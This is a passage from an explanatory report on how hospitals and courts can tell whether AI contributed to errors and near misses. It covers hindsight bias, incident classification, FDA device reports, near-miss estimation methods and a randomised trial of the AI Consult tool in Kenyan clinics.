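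Lehner and Yeo warn that when the answer is less obvious, hindsight can lead reviewers to blame the AI too often. They also expect experts to underestimate how many errors the AI prevents. But they did not test people who review AI errors. They rely on general research about overconfidence and hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

Hindsight can make a reviewer overestimate the chance that the AI influenced an error. Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour after the AI wrongly reports no cancer. Radiologists like her find such a tumour alone half the time, and when they disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer half the time. In 100 readings where the AI makes this error, they would miss 50 tumours anyway and another 25 because of the AI. The chance that the AI influenced this miss is therefore 25/75, or one third. But a reviewer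 who has seen the tumour circled on the scan may believe that 90% of radiologists would have found it alone. The same calculation then gives 10 independent misses and 45 AI-influenced ones, which raises the estimated chance to 82%.

Outcome bias is a related mistake, in which people judge a decision by its result. Suppose two doctors sign the same methotrexate refill after reading the same advice. A pharmacist stops one refill, but the other is dispensed and poisons the patient. Reviewers may call the second doctor careless and give little thought to the first, although both made the same decision with the same information.

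Outcomes also affect which cases get reviewed. In Lehner and Yeo's invented cancer example, a hospital discovers 80% of the misses the AI causes, because a missed cancer usually leads to an inquiry. It discovers 10% of the false alarms the AI causes, but only 1% of the errors the AI prevents, because it rarely investigates a correct diagnosis. The hospital's files would therefore contain about 15 of the 80 errors the AI causes per 1,000 patients, and about one of the 115 it prevents. Even if reviewers judged every file perfectly, anyone who read only the files would think the AI was doing great harm.

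Another selection problem, according to Mui and colleagues, is that staff are more likely to report a near miss as AI-related if they recognise that the AI was involved.

### Testing the judgement on people who don't know the answer

To guard against hindsight, the hospital can mix the methotrexate refill in with ordinary cases, as it would a disputed scan. It could ask ten primary care doctors to process 30 refill requests without AI. One would be the original request, with the same records and photograph of the bottle, but nothing the hospital learned later.

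The other 29 requests are controls. Most should be ordinary refills, because doctors who find a hazard in every second file will become unusually suspicious. A few should contain other known hazards, to check whether the doctors are paying attention. If a doctor queries half of the harmless refills, her query about the methotrexate is weak evidence that she can recognise the danger.

Suppose three of the ten doctors sign the daily dose. That is some evidence that the original doctor would have caught the error alone, but it doesn't show what effect the AI had. The hospital could give the same requests to ten more doctors, with the AI's original answer to the methotrexate request and ordinary AI advice on the others. If seven of them sign the daily dose, the AI appears to have raised the error rate from 30% to 70%. By the calculation used for trials, at least 40/70, or 57%, of the errors made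 with the AI's advice would be AI-influenced.

However, twenty doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point difference runs from roughly zero to 80 points. The doctors also know they are taking part in an exercise, and they have no patients waiting. Because of the cost, a hospital would probably reserve the exercise for serious cases or recurring errors.

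Often the right verdict will be "cannot be determined". Reviewers should be allowed to give it, because otherwise they have to guess, and hindsight will bias their guesses towards blaming the AI. The hospital can require them to name the missing evidence, so that they don't use this verdict just to avoid an awkward conclusion. For example, they might write that the software didn't save the doctor's first judgement, which would have settled the question. Mui and colleagues take a similar approach to missing information in general. They would continue the review, record the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, treat it as a governance weakness that needs its own correction.

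### From failed checks to a correction

Mui and colleagues trace how a risk entered and spread, from the patient's information through the AI's output and the clinician's response to the point where someone noticed it. They call this tool-in-loop attribution, and they reject the "false choice" between attributing an event entirely to the AI and entirely to the clinician. In the extended methotrexate case, the old clinic left out the frequency, the bottle had the wrong one, the AI accepted it, the doctor signed the prescription and the pharmacist didn't question it. A different action at any of these points might have prevented the poisoning.

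Reviewers can still ask whether the error was AI-influenced. That only means asking whether the AI made a difference, and if it did, the doctor and the pharmacist still contributed. Researchers have proposed ways to divide responsibility numerically between the parties, but reviewers don't need a number to decide what to fix.

The group then classifies the event in four parts:

| Part | Meaning | Methotrexate case |
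|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | Incomplete records, and a pill bottle that says "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the AI, or the work around it, produced the risk | The AI deferred to a wrong outside source and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | How the event affected care | An inappropriate recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
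| Corrective action | What the hospital will change | An automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills |

Some corrections work whether or not the error would have happened without the AI. An automatic check for daily methotrexate would stop the refill whether the mistake came from the AI, the doctor or the bottle, so the hospital can install it even if the reviewers' finding is "cannot be determined". Withdrawing the AI, by contrast, would have helped only if the error was AI-influenced.

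Mui and colleagues want each correction to have a named owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan. They describe the process as blame-free "but not accountability-free". They also recommend that the reviewing body be independent of the AI's developers and suppliers. That body also needs the authority to assign work to other departments, or its reviews may describe what happened without leading to any changes.

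Their evidence that reviewers can apply the classification consistently is limited. Two clinicians independently classified five illustrative cases on all four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications. The paper identifies the raters only as SB and PM, initials that match two of its four authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui. People who helped to develop a classification are likely to understand it the same way, but it is not yet known whether a pharmacist and a software engineer at another hospital would.

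The cases were also much simpler than real incidents. The researchers obtained them by giving four written prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and one to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five cases concern medication, and each has a clear fault and references that explain it. No clinician acted on the advice, so the raters didn't have to reconcile conflicting accounts or decide how much a person had relied on the AI. The raters described each part in words instead of choosing from a fixed list, and the paper doesn't explain how similar two descriptions had to be to count as agreement.

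The sample is also small. The four classifications of each case are closely related, so the 20 agreements are more like five independent results. Agreement on all five cases gives a 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate that starts at about 48%. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing with different reviewers, institutions and tools. Even a successful test would show only that reviewers agree, and they could all share the same hindsight bias.

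### Labelling features as necessary or sufficient

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues looked for causes in 214 workplace incidents rather than reconstructing one case in detail. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. The researchers surveyed workers about the traits they wanted an AI to have for particular tasks, using 12 pairs of opposites such as practical and imaginative. A language model then read the news reports and answered two questions about each trait.

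The question labelled "sufficient" was whether the AI had shown a trait when the worker needed the opposite, such as being imaginative when the worker needed it to be practical. The question labelled "necessary" was whether the incident would still have occurred if the AI had not shown that trait. The researchers attributed an incident to a mismatch if the answer to the first question was yes, the answer to the second was no, and the workers in the survey had also preferred the opposite trait. On this basis, they attributed 179 of the 214 incidents (84%) to mismatches.

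The "sufficient" label is misleading because the question establishes only that the mismatch was present, not that it was enough to cause the incident. An AI that invents a court case won't cause an incident if the lawyer looks up the citation and removes it.

The "necessary" question is counterfactual, but it compares the AI with a better AI rather than with no AI. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. A more precise AI would have warned the doctor about the methotrexate, so the AI's imprecision would count as necessary for the poisoning. But if the doctor would have signed the refill without any AI, the error would still be independent. The "necessary" label could help a designer decide what to improve, but it can't show whether the person would have made the mistake alone.

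An incident can also have several necessary causes. The model found at least two mismatches in 145 of the 214 incidents, and a person's failure to check the output may have been necessary as well. The 84% therefore does not measure how much responsibility the AI bears.

To check the labels, two researchers independently reviewed the model's answers for 100 randomly selected incidents and marked whether they agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.87 between the two researchers and 0.90 between their joint verdict and the model. These figures are high, but the researchers saw the model's answers before judging the incidents, which could have led them to accept its mistakes. For a simpler question, whether an incident had happened at work, they labelled 100 incidents themselves before comparing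 their labels with the model's. Agreement was only 0.66 at first, and rose to 0.85 on the same incidents after they revised the instructions.

Agreement also can't reveal facts that the news reports left out, such as what a worker would have decided without the AI. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that their method can't establish causation as a controlled experiment would. They still suggest that developers may be responsible for about three quarters of the mismatches, because developers in a separate survey preferred the trait that workers didn't want. That survey shows what developers tend to favour but isn't evidence of why a particular company designed its product as it did.

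### What American device reports can attribute

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a much larger collection of incident reports. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and patients and clinicians can report problems voluntarily. Researchers have used these reports to look for harm from AI, but many don't contain enough information to identify the AI's role.

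*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports about devices that use AI. The researchers judged 108 of them (25.2%) to be potentially related to the AI, and found too little information to classify another 148 (34.5%). The share that was potentially AI-related could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. Even a report judged potentially related may not show whether a clinician would have made the same decision without the device.

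The categories that reporters choose can be misleading too. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, two of which recorded deaths. Both deaths were of people who used the same blood glucose monitor, and neither report's account linked the death to the device. One injury report involved a heart analysis that had wrongly come back negative. The manufacturer investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and the software had worked properly. Some events reported as malfunctions were also user errors, including one in which a person had used expired test strips. Reviewers would often struggle to reconstruct such events, since 32% of the reports had no date for the event and none gave its location.

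Other analyses have the same problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death across 36 devices, but these are categories of reports and don't establish that the AI was the cause. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts reports up to August 2024 into 27 types of device problem, but its software type combines AI systems with ordinary programs.

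Reports that attribute a problem to the user need as much care as those that attribute it to the device. Babic and colleagues cite an analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021 in which 10 of the 18 problems with how people used AI devices harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 problems with the devices themselves.

Five of those reports came from people who had used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and received the result "normal sinus rhythm". The manufacturer called these use errors because the monitor detects irregular rhythms and isn't designed to detect heart attacks. One person delayed getting help because of the result, two did not delay, and the reports on the other two are unclear. The person who delayed made an AI-influenced error by misreading an output that may have been correct. The two who did not delay made no such error, but the manufacturer classified their cases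 as use errors too.

Comparing the number of reports before and after a company adds AI to a product doesn't show whether the AI caused errors. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that gained a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so on the market, before the change. If reports increased afterwards, the algorithm might be the cause, but surgeons might also have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems. The reports don't include the number of operations, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

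A small number of reports doesn't prove that a device is safe. Babic and colleagues imagine an AI tool meant to help doctors in an emergency department decide which patients to see first. The doctors find it useless and start to ignore it, but nobody reports a malfunction, so neither the regulator nor other hospitals learn that anything is wrong.

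## Detecting and counting near misses

Regulators learn mainly about events that someone noticed and reported. They never hear about many errors in AI-assisted work, because a doctor rejects the wrong suggestion, a pharmacist stops the order or the patient is lucky. An organisation that records these near misses can find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. But a single total is hard to interpret, because it combines near misses the AI caused with those where it prevented harm.

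### Four kinds of near miss

Near misses differ in where the error came from and what stopped it:

| Kind of near miss | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The user catches an AI error | The software proposes ten times the right dose and the doctor corrects it | How often the AI is wrong, and how alert its users are |
| The AI catches a human error | The doctor types ten times the right dose and the software warns her | How much the AI helps, and what would happen if it failed |
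| A designed check catches either error later | The doctor signs the wrong dose and the pharmacist stops it | How many errors get past both the doctor and the software |
| Nobody catches the error, but luck prevents harm | The pharmacist dispenses the wrong dose, but the patient never collects it | Where the organisation has no working protection |

Suppose a hospital records 100 near misses in a month. Users caught 40 AI errors, the AI caught 45 human errors, later checks caught 12 errors, and luck prevented harm in the other three cases. The supplier then improves the AI, which catches 75 human errors the next month. The total rises to 130, although the hospital is safer. If the lucky escapes doubled from three to six, the total would hardly change, although those cases came closest to injury.

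The hospital should also sort the errors that later checks catch into AI errors and human errors. Otherwise, a pharmacist who starts catching more wrong doses can't tell whether the software or the doctors have got worse.

A user who rejects a wrong suggestion and decides correctly has made no error to attribute. If she accepts a wrong dose and a pharmacist catches it, attribution matters because the near miss may be AI-influenced or independent.

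As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, proposes two fields that help sort events: whether the event reached the patient, and how it was discovered (through a person, an alarm, the patient or chance). Where AI is in use, "alarm" is too broad, because it could mean a warning from the AI or from a separate safety system. As'ad also classes errors that reach a patient without causing harm as "no-harm incidents" rather than near misses, so hospitals need to compare definitions before they compare figures.

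### Two court cases that did not exist

Establishing what stopped an error can be difficult. The High Court's judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026) concerned two people in England whose extradition Romania sought. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which acted for the Romanian courts, prepared a document dated 3 June 2025 that cited earlier cases. Two of them, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, did not exist.

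Both citations appeared again in a document that a junior barrister prepared nine days later. In September, a judge gave permission for the appeals, and again nobody noticed the problem. On 3 February 2026, a week before the hearing, the appellants' lawyers told the CPS that they could not find the cases. The CPS apologised and later said that the citations had probably come from generative AI. It described the "operative cause" as human error, because the lawyer who reviewed the document had not properly checked it.

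If the CPS is right about the source of the citations, this was very probably an AI-influenced error, as with the invented case law in the South African filing. The lawyer's failure to check the document was a second cause, which explains how the citations reached the court but not where they came from.

The CPS first told the court that its own barristers had not spotted the error until the appellants' lawyers raised it. In June 2026, it corrected this account to say that the junior barrister had also been unable to find the cases, and had told the CPS shortly before the appellants' lawyers did. The judge had circulated a draft judgment containing the wrong account before the CPS corrected it. An organisation is less likely to need to correct its account four months later if it records who caught an error, and how, on the day it is caught.

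Opposing lawyers have good reason to check each other's citations, so the catch was not entirely luck. But the CPS's own review had failed, and the false citations stayed in the case for eight months. Apolitical similarly argues that the earlier stages were not designed to catch this kind of error. The judge concluded that the citations had no effect on the argument or the outcome, because they came to light before the hearing.

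CPS managers then reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. Even if they would have recognised every invented citation, finding none in 78 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The judgment doesn't record how many of those cases the lawyer used AI in. If it was only 20, the rate among AI-assisted cases could be as high as 14%. Apolitical adds that the review covered only one person, and that it matters more whether colleagues can still work in the same way. The CPS did remind its extradition lawyers to check their submissions, and it reviewed its internal processes.

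### Voluntary reports

A person who reports a near miss can explain what happened and describe a danger nobody had anticipated, but staff report very few near misses. *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, a Columbia University Irving Medical Center interview with the patient-safety researcher Jason Adelman, compares two ways of finding orders that doctors placed for the wrong patient. In one study, staff reported an average of nine a year per hospital, while an automatic search found more than 5,000 in a year at a large medical centre.

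The larger figure seems to be an estimate for four hospitals combined, which would be about 1,300 per hospital. That is still more than 140 times the number of voluntary reports, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

As'ad lists workload, fear and the reporting culture among the reasons for under-reporting, and notes that they suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm. AI adds other obstacles to reporting. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, that staff may not know which parts of their work involve AI. Patients often can't see the AI, so they are unlikely to mention it when they complain. Joyce and colleagues suggest a simple "thumbs down" button for strange outputs, which would take less effort than a full report. Users can still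 only report errors they recognise, so an invented drug name will attract more reports than a plausible wrong dose.

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger searches electronic records for a pattern that usually means someone has made an error. The retract-and-reorder trigger looks for orders placed for the wrong patient. According to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, it flags an order if a clinician cancels it within 10 minutes and then places an identical order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) review this and other methods in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, which covers 15 papers.

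Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested how often the flagged events were real errors. They confirmed 170 of 223 as errors, or 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Using this trigger, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patients in 2009.

The 76.2% is the share of flagged events that were errors. It doesn't measure how many wrong-patient orders the trigger missed. If a doctor never notices her mistake, she won't cancel the order, and the trigger won't flag it.

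Confirming a near miss depends on reaching the clinician while she still remembers it. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new events every 30 minutes. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours and asks open questions about what happened, without asking her to admit an error. Two other clinicians then judge independently whether the event was an error, and they count uncertain cases as false alarms. Such interviews can also correct mistaken ideas about causes. Interviews traced 80.6% of the orders that doctors placed for the wrong patient to interruptions, and only 10.6% to clicking on the next name in a list, the explanation that earlier focus groups and surveys had suggested.

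The same approach can find other kinds of error. Spector and colleagues found that clinicians in their health system cancelled 385,965 of one year's 21.4 million orders within half an hour. About 11,500 of the cancelled orders matched the wrong-patient pattern. In another 112,000 or so, the clinician reordered the same thing for the same patient but changed a detail, such as the dose. Some of these changes aren't corrections. A switch from 29 to 30 units of insulin may only reflect what the pharmacy has in stock, while a switch from 3 to 30 probably corrects a slip.

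Shorter time limits make a trigger more accurate but cause it to miss more events. For orders with the wrong frequency, Spector and colleagues confirmed 130 of 151 events (86%) when they allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation and 10 for the new order. With limits of five and two minutes, they confirmed 72 of 80 (90%), but the number of flagged events in the full data fell from 13,186 to 5,643.

Most retract-and-reorder events are errors that people made and noticed themselves, so they should be counted separately from errors that AI caused or caught. Spector and colleagues' searches also exclude computer-generated orders. To find AI errors, a hospital could instead flag every AI suggestion that a doctor accepts, cancels within half an hour and replaces with something different. It would still have to ask the doctor whether the suggestion was wrong or a new test result had changed her mind.

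### Override and edit logs

Logs of rejected or edited AI suggestions are another source of data on near misses, but a rejection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the prescribing students sometimes overrode correct warnings and ordered the dangerous drug. Some doctors in the Kenyan clinics left AI Consult's warnings unresolved, and each of those warnings may have been a false alarm or correct but ignored.

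The organisation therefore has to check a random sample of rejected suggestions against the right answers. Suppose users reject 200 of 2,000 AI suggestions in a month. Experts review 50 of the 200 and find that the AI was wrong in 30. Scaled up, this suggests that users caught about 120 AI errors and rejected about 80 correct suggestions.

Edits need similar treatment, because most of them may concern style. A doctor who changes "daily" to "weekly" in a methotrexate prescription may save a life, but software that counts changed words would give that edit less weight than a rewritten greeting. An edit log also can't show which errors users left in.

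### Audits

In an audit, the hospital draws a random sample of decisions, including those in which the doctor accepted the AI's suggestion and no one complained, and an expert works out the right answer for each. The expert should do this before seeing the AI's output, because it could mislead her in the same way it may have misled the original doctor.

In the example, users accepted 1,800 of the 2,000 suggestions. Suppose the auditor checks 300 of these and finds five AI errors. The hospital would then estimate that about 30 errors got through. Adding the 120 that users caught gives an estimated total of about 150 AI errors.

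The estimate is imprecise because uncaught errors are rare. Five in 300 is compatible with 10 to 70 errors among the 1,800 suggestions. To narrow the range, the hospital would have to audit many more cases, which takes expert time. It can concentrate the audit on riskier drugs or patients, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the total.

Audits can also find errors, such as a wrong dose, that no check stopped but that by luck did no harm. Triggers and edit logs would miss these errors because nobody corrected them.

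### Planted test errors

A hospital can also insert known errors into real work and count how many its staff catch. It might change some of the AI's suggested doses to wrong ones before doctors see them. To avoid injuring patients, the software would have to block the order if a doctor accepted a wrong dose, and then show the doctor the correct one.

Planted errors measure the catch rate during ordinary work, unlike the experiments that gave people wrong advice on test cases. Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, even if they don't know when. Otherwise they may feel deceived, and may stop reporting their own mistakes if they think their employer is trying to trap them.

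### Estimating the errors nobody caught

Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors in its AI suggestions, and users catch 40, or 80%. In the same period, they catch 120 real AI errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

real errors = 120 / 0.80 = 150,

so 30 real errors got past them. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The hospital would therefore have had between 135 and 179 real errors, and between 15 and 59 of them got through.

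The result matches the audit only because the invented numbers are consistent with each other. With real data, a large gap between the result and the audit would be a reason to check the assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If users catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, there were 200 real errors, and 80 got through instead of 30. To reduce this problem, the hospital can plant errors that its AI has made before. But it knows only about those that someone discovered, which may be easier to spot than the rest.

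The second method uses two independent checks and needs no planted errors. Two pharmacists review the same orders without seeing each other's work. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second pharmacist therefore found 12 of the first pharmacist's 40, or 30%. If she also found 30% of all the errors, then

all errors = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together, the pharmacists found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, which leaves 42 of the estimated 100 unseen. Because they had only 12 errors in common, the range for the total is wide, roughly 65 to 130. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals live in an area, by marking some and counting how many marked ones they catch the next time.

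This calculation uses the overlap between the errors that two checkers find, so both need a copy of the original orders. The ordinary sequence of checks in a hospital won't work, because if the pharmacist corrects each error before a nurse sees the order, the nurse can't find the same errors.

Each assumption biases the estimate in a known direction when it fails:

| Method | How the assumption fails | Estimate of uncaught errors |
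|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones | Too low |
| Planted errors | Planted errors are harder to spot than real ones | Too high |
| Planted errors | Staff recognise the tests | Too low |
| Planted errors | Staff correct some real errors without recording them | Too low |
| Planted errors | Some of the "real errors" were correct outputs | Too high |
| Two checks | Both checkers tend to find the same easy errors | Too low |
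| Two checks | Each checker specialises in different errors | Too high |
| Two checks | Neither checker could ever find some of the errors | Too low |
| Two checks | Each checker flags some orders that were correct | Too high |
| Two checks | The hospital fails to match errors that both checkers found | Too high |

Some errors are hard for most people to spot, so two checks will usually give an estimate that is too low. Suppose the orders contained another 50 errors that looked normal to any pharmacist. The calculation would still give 100, although the true total would be 150. Using different kinds of check, such as a pharmacist and a laboratory test, makes it less likely that both will miss the same errors.

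Planted errors can also change how people work. If they make staff more alert, staff will catch more real errors during the test too. The hospital's estimate of how many errors get through may still be right for the test period, but it would be too low for an ordinary month.

Both methods can estimate how many wrong AI outputs people accepted, but the hospital still needs an unaided baseline to tell how many of those became AI-influenced errors.

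### From counts to rates

The number of reported near misses is the product of four quantities:

reports = uses of the AI × errors per use × share caught × share of catches reported.

Suppose staff use the AI 1,000 times in a month, it is wrong 5% of the time, and staff catch 80% of its errors and report a quarter of those. The hospital receives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 10 reports. If it receives 20 the next month, the AI's error rate may have doubled, or the rate may be unchanged and staff may have used the AI twice as often or reported half of the errors they caught.

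Reports can fall because users are catching fewer errors. If users start to trust the AI more and catch only 40% of its errors, the hospital receives five reports instead of 10, but the number of errors that get through rises from 10 to 30. A manager who watched only the number of reports would think that safety had improved.

To interpret a count, the hospital has to divide it by the number of opportunities for that event. The right denominator depends on what the hospital wants to know:

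| What the hospital wants to know | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI is wrong | All AI errors, including estimated uncaught ones | AI outputs |
| How well users catch AI errors | AI errors that users catch | AI errors that users see |
| How well the AI catches human errors | Human errors that the AI catches | Human errors in the cases it checks |
| How well a later check works | Errors that the check stops | Errors that reach the check |
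| How often the hospital depends on luck | Uncaught errors that do no harm | All uncaught errors |

Only the first denominator comes straight from the software's logs. The others include errors that nobody noticed, so the hospital has to estimate them with audits, planted errors or two checks.

Common hospital measures of near misses adjust for the amount of care, but not for how often staff use AI. As'ad suggests starting with near misses per 1,000 patient-days, then using more specific denominators, such as 10,000 doses for a pharmacy or 1,000 specimens for a laboratory. If a ward doubles its use of an AI while the number of patients stays the same, its near misses per patient-day could double even though the AI is no more error-prone.

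As'ad also proposes a Near Miss Index, which gives serious events more weight by multiplying the number of events at each level of severity by a score and adding up the results. Because the index is a sum, it also rises when staff use the AI more or report more. He recommends reading it together with harm, reporting volume and surveys of safety culture.

Even a correctly calculated rate varies by chance. As'ad recommends control charts, which plot a rate over time with limits for how much it would normally vary. A month outside the limits deserves investigation. Hospital data often vary more than simple chance would predict. When they do, the usual limits are too narrow, and he recommends an adjusted version of the chart.

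Error rates are also only comparable when they cover similar work. In a trial described by Columbia University Irving Medical Center, clinicians who could open only one patient record at a time made 88 wrong-patient errors per 100,000 ordering sessions, compared with 91 for those who could open up to four. Within the second group, errors increased with the number of open records, but most of this pattern disappeared when the researchers adjusted for where people worked. Clinicians in busy hospital departments opened more records and made more errors. An AI that staff use mainly in emergencies could similarly appear dangerous because of the setting in which they use it.

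### Do near misses predict serious harm?

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent serious injuries by reducing minor events. Critics such as the safety specialist Fred Manuele object that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records are no longer available. They also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. A factory could prevent hundreds of small cuts without making an explosion any less likely.

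Spector and colleagues defend the use of near misses in medicine, writing that they occur up to 100 times as often as errors that reach the patient and follow the same causal pathway. This frequency lets researchers test a safety measure without waiting for enough patients to be harmed. Adelman and colleagues tested two such measures across 901,776 ordering sessions. An alert that asked clinicians to verify the patient's identity reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, and requiring them to re-enter the identification reduced the odds by 40%.

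Near misses can be common without having the same causes as serious harm. For orders on the wrong patient, the causes are probably the same, because an interruption can lead a doctor to open the wrong record whether or not she notices the mistake a minute later. Shared causes are less likely when the near misses and the harm involve different kinds of AI error. A lawyer can detect an invented court case by searching for it, but the search won't reveal that the AI has misdescribed a real one.

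Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious errors, of which users catch 95, and 10 subtle errors, of which they catch two. This gives 97 near misses and 13 uncaught errors. The supplier then eliminates 80 of the obvious errors, and users catch 19 of the remaining 20. Near misses fall to 21, a drop of 78%, but uncaught errors fall only from 13 to nine, a drop of 31%. If the subtle errors are also more dangerous, the drop in serious harm will be smaller still.

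An organisation should not multiply its near misses by a fixed ratio to predict injuries. It can use them to find weaknesses, and to compare how often similar errors occur if the way it catches and reports them hasn't changed. To learn whether near misses of a certain type predict harm, it would have to track both over time. Since serious harm is rare, this would probably require data from many organisations.

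### What reporting schemes ask for

Several bodies, including the American standards agency NIST, now ask organisations to record AI near misses. According to Apolitical's summary, NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI risks recommends recording and tracking errors, near misses and negative impacts. The profile also encourages organisations to keep logs, version histories and records of changes, which would help a reviewer establish which software produced an error. But NIST counts an event as an AI incident only if it contributed to harm, so an organisation that logged only events meeting this definition would leave out its near misses.

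Guidance for American hospitals is more specific. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition that promotes responsible AI in medicine, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. It advises hospitals to treat an AI's contribution to a near miss or harm as a patient safety event and log it in their existing incident systems. Its examples are unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major drop in performance after an update. It also advises hospitals to share reports, without identifying details, through an independent organisation. According to the National Law Review, one option is CHAI's Health AI Registry, which pools such reports so that hospitals can learn from each other.

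Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals record all safety events and close calls to measure how often they occur and how serious they are. They report that Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone ticks it, a clinician who specialises in AI joins the review and records the severity, root cause, corrective steps and potential for harm, even when no harm occurred. Dashboards then show adjusted counts by severity, AI tool and location. Their white paper contains no figures from these dashboards, so it doesn't show whether Duke Health detects more near misses with the flag.

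The flag also depends on someone suspecting that AI was involved. Duke Health could compensate by auditing a sample of unflagged reports and checking the software logs. It would also need to record what stopped each error, since a near miss that a pharmacist caught needs a different response from one that ended well by chance.

ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to cover AI errors, including those caught before they reach a patient. Clinicians and hospitals can submit reports confidentially and for free. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with whoever submitted it, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious hazards.

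ECRI's announcement of the expansion included survey results but no counts from the network itself. Of 124 respondents, most of whom managed quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

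The 31% and the 9% are shares of respondents, not of errors, so they don't show that people caught about 70% of AI errors. One respondent might have seen a single wrong output while another had seen hundreds. Managers also hear mainly about errors that someone has noticed, and more than a third of the respondents couldn't tell whether they had encountered any. According to NIST (2026), best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring AI after deployment are still at an early stage. Combining hospitals' reports can reveal shared dangers, but it can't show how often they occur until hospitals record AI use and estimate uncaught errors in comparable ways.

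## A deployment measured from several sides: AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has an unusually full record of how an AI affected its clinicians' decisions. Researchers there have randomised clinicians, logged AI output hidden from clinicians, reviewed safety reports and phoned patients afterwards. The results don't all agree, partly because each method measures something different.

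### How the tool works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Each time she finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, a tool called AI Consult sends her notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she has to acknowledge before she continues, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

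AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written, so Penda's records can hold her first entry, the alert and her final entry. This is close to asking her to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's feedback, except that she can keep typing and knows a check is coming.

These alerts belong to the tool's second version. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave written advice when a clinician clicked a button.

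### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the second version over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, from late January to mid-April 2025. The two groups compared add up to 39,579 visits. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the alerts, and the tool ran in shadow mode for the other half.

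A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing that the study concerned an AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After the first month, which Penda treated as an induction period, the group with alerts made fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
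|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 0.26 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 0.22 |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 34.5% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The tool therefore prevented more errors than it introduced. But by the formula for trials, the AI-influenced share of the errors made with AI Consult could still be anywhere from 0% to about 88% for treatment and from 0% to 100% for diagnosis.

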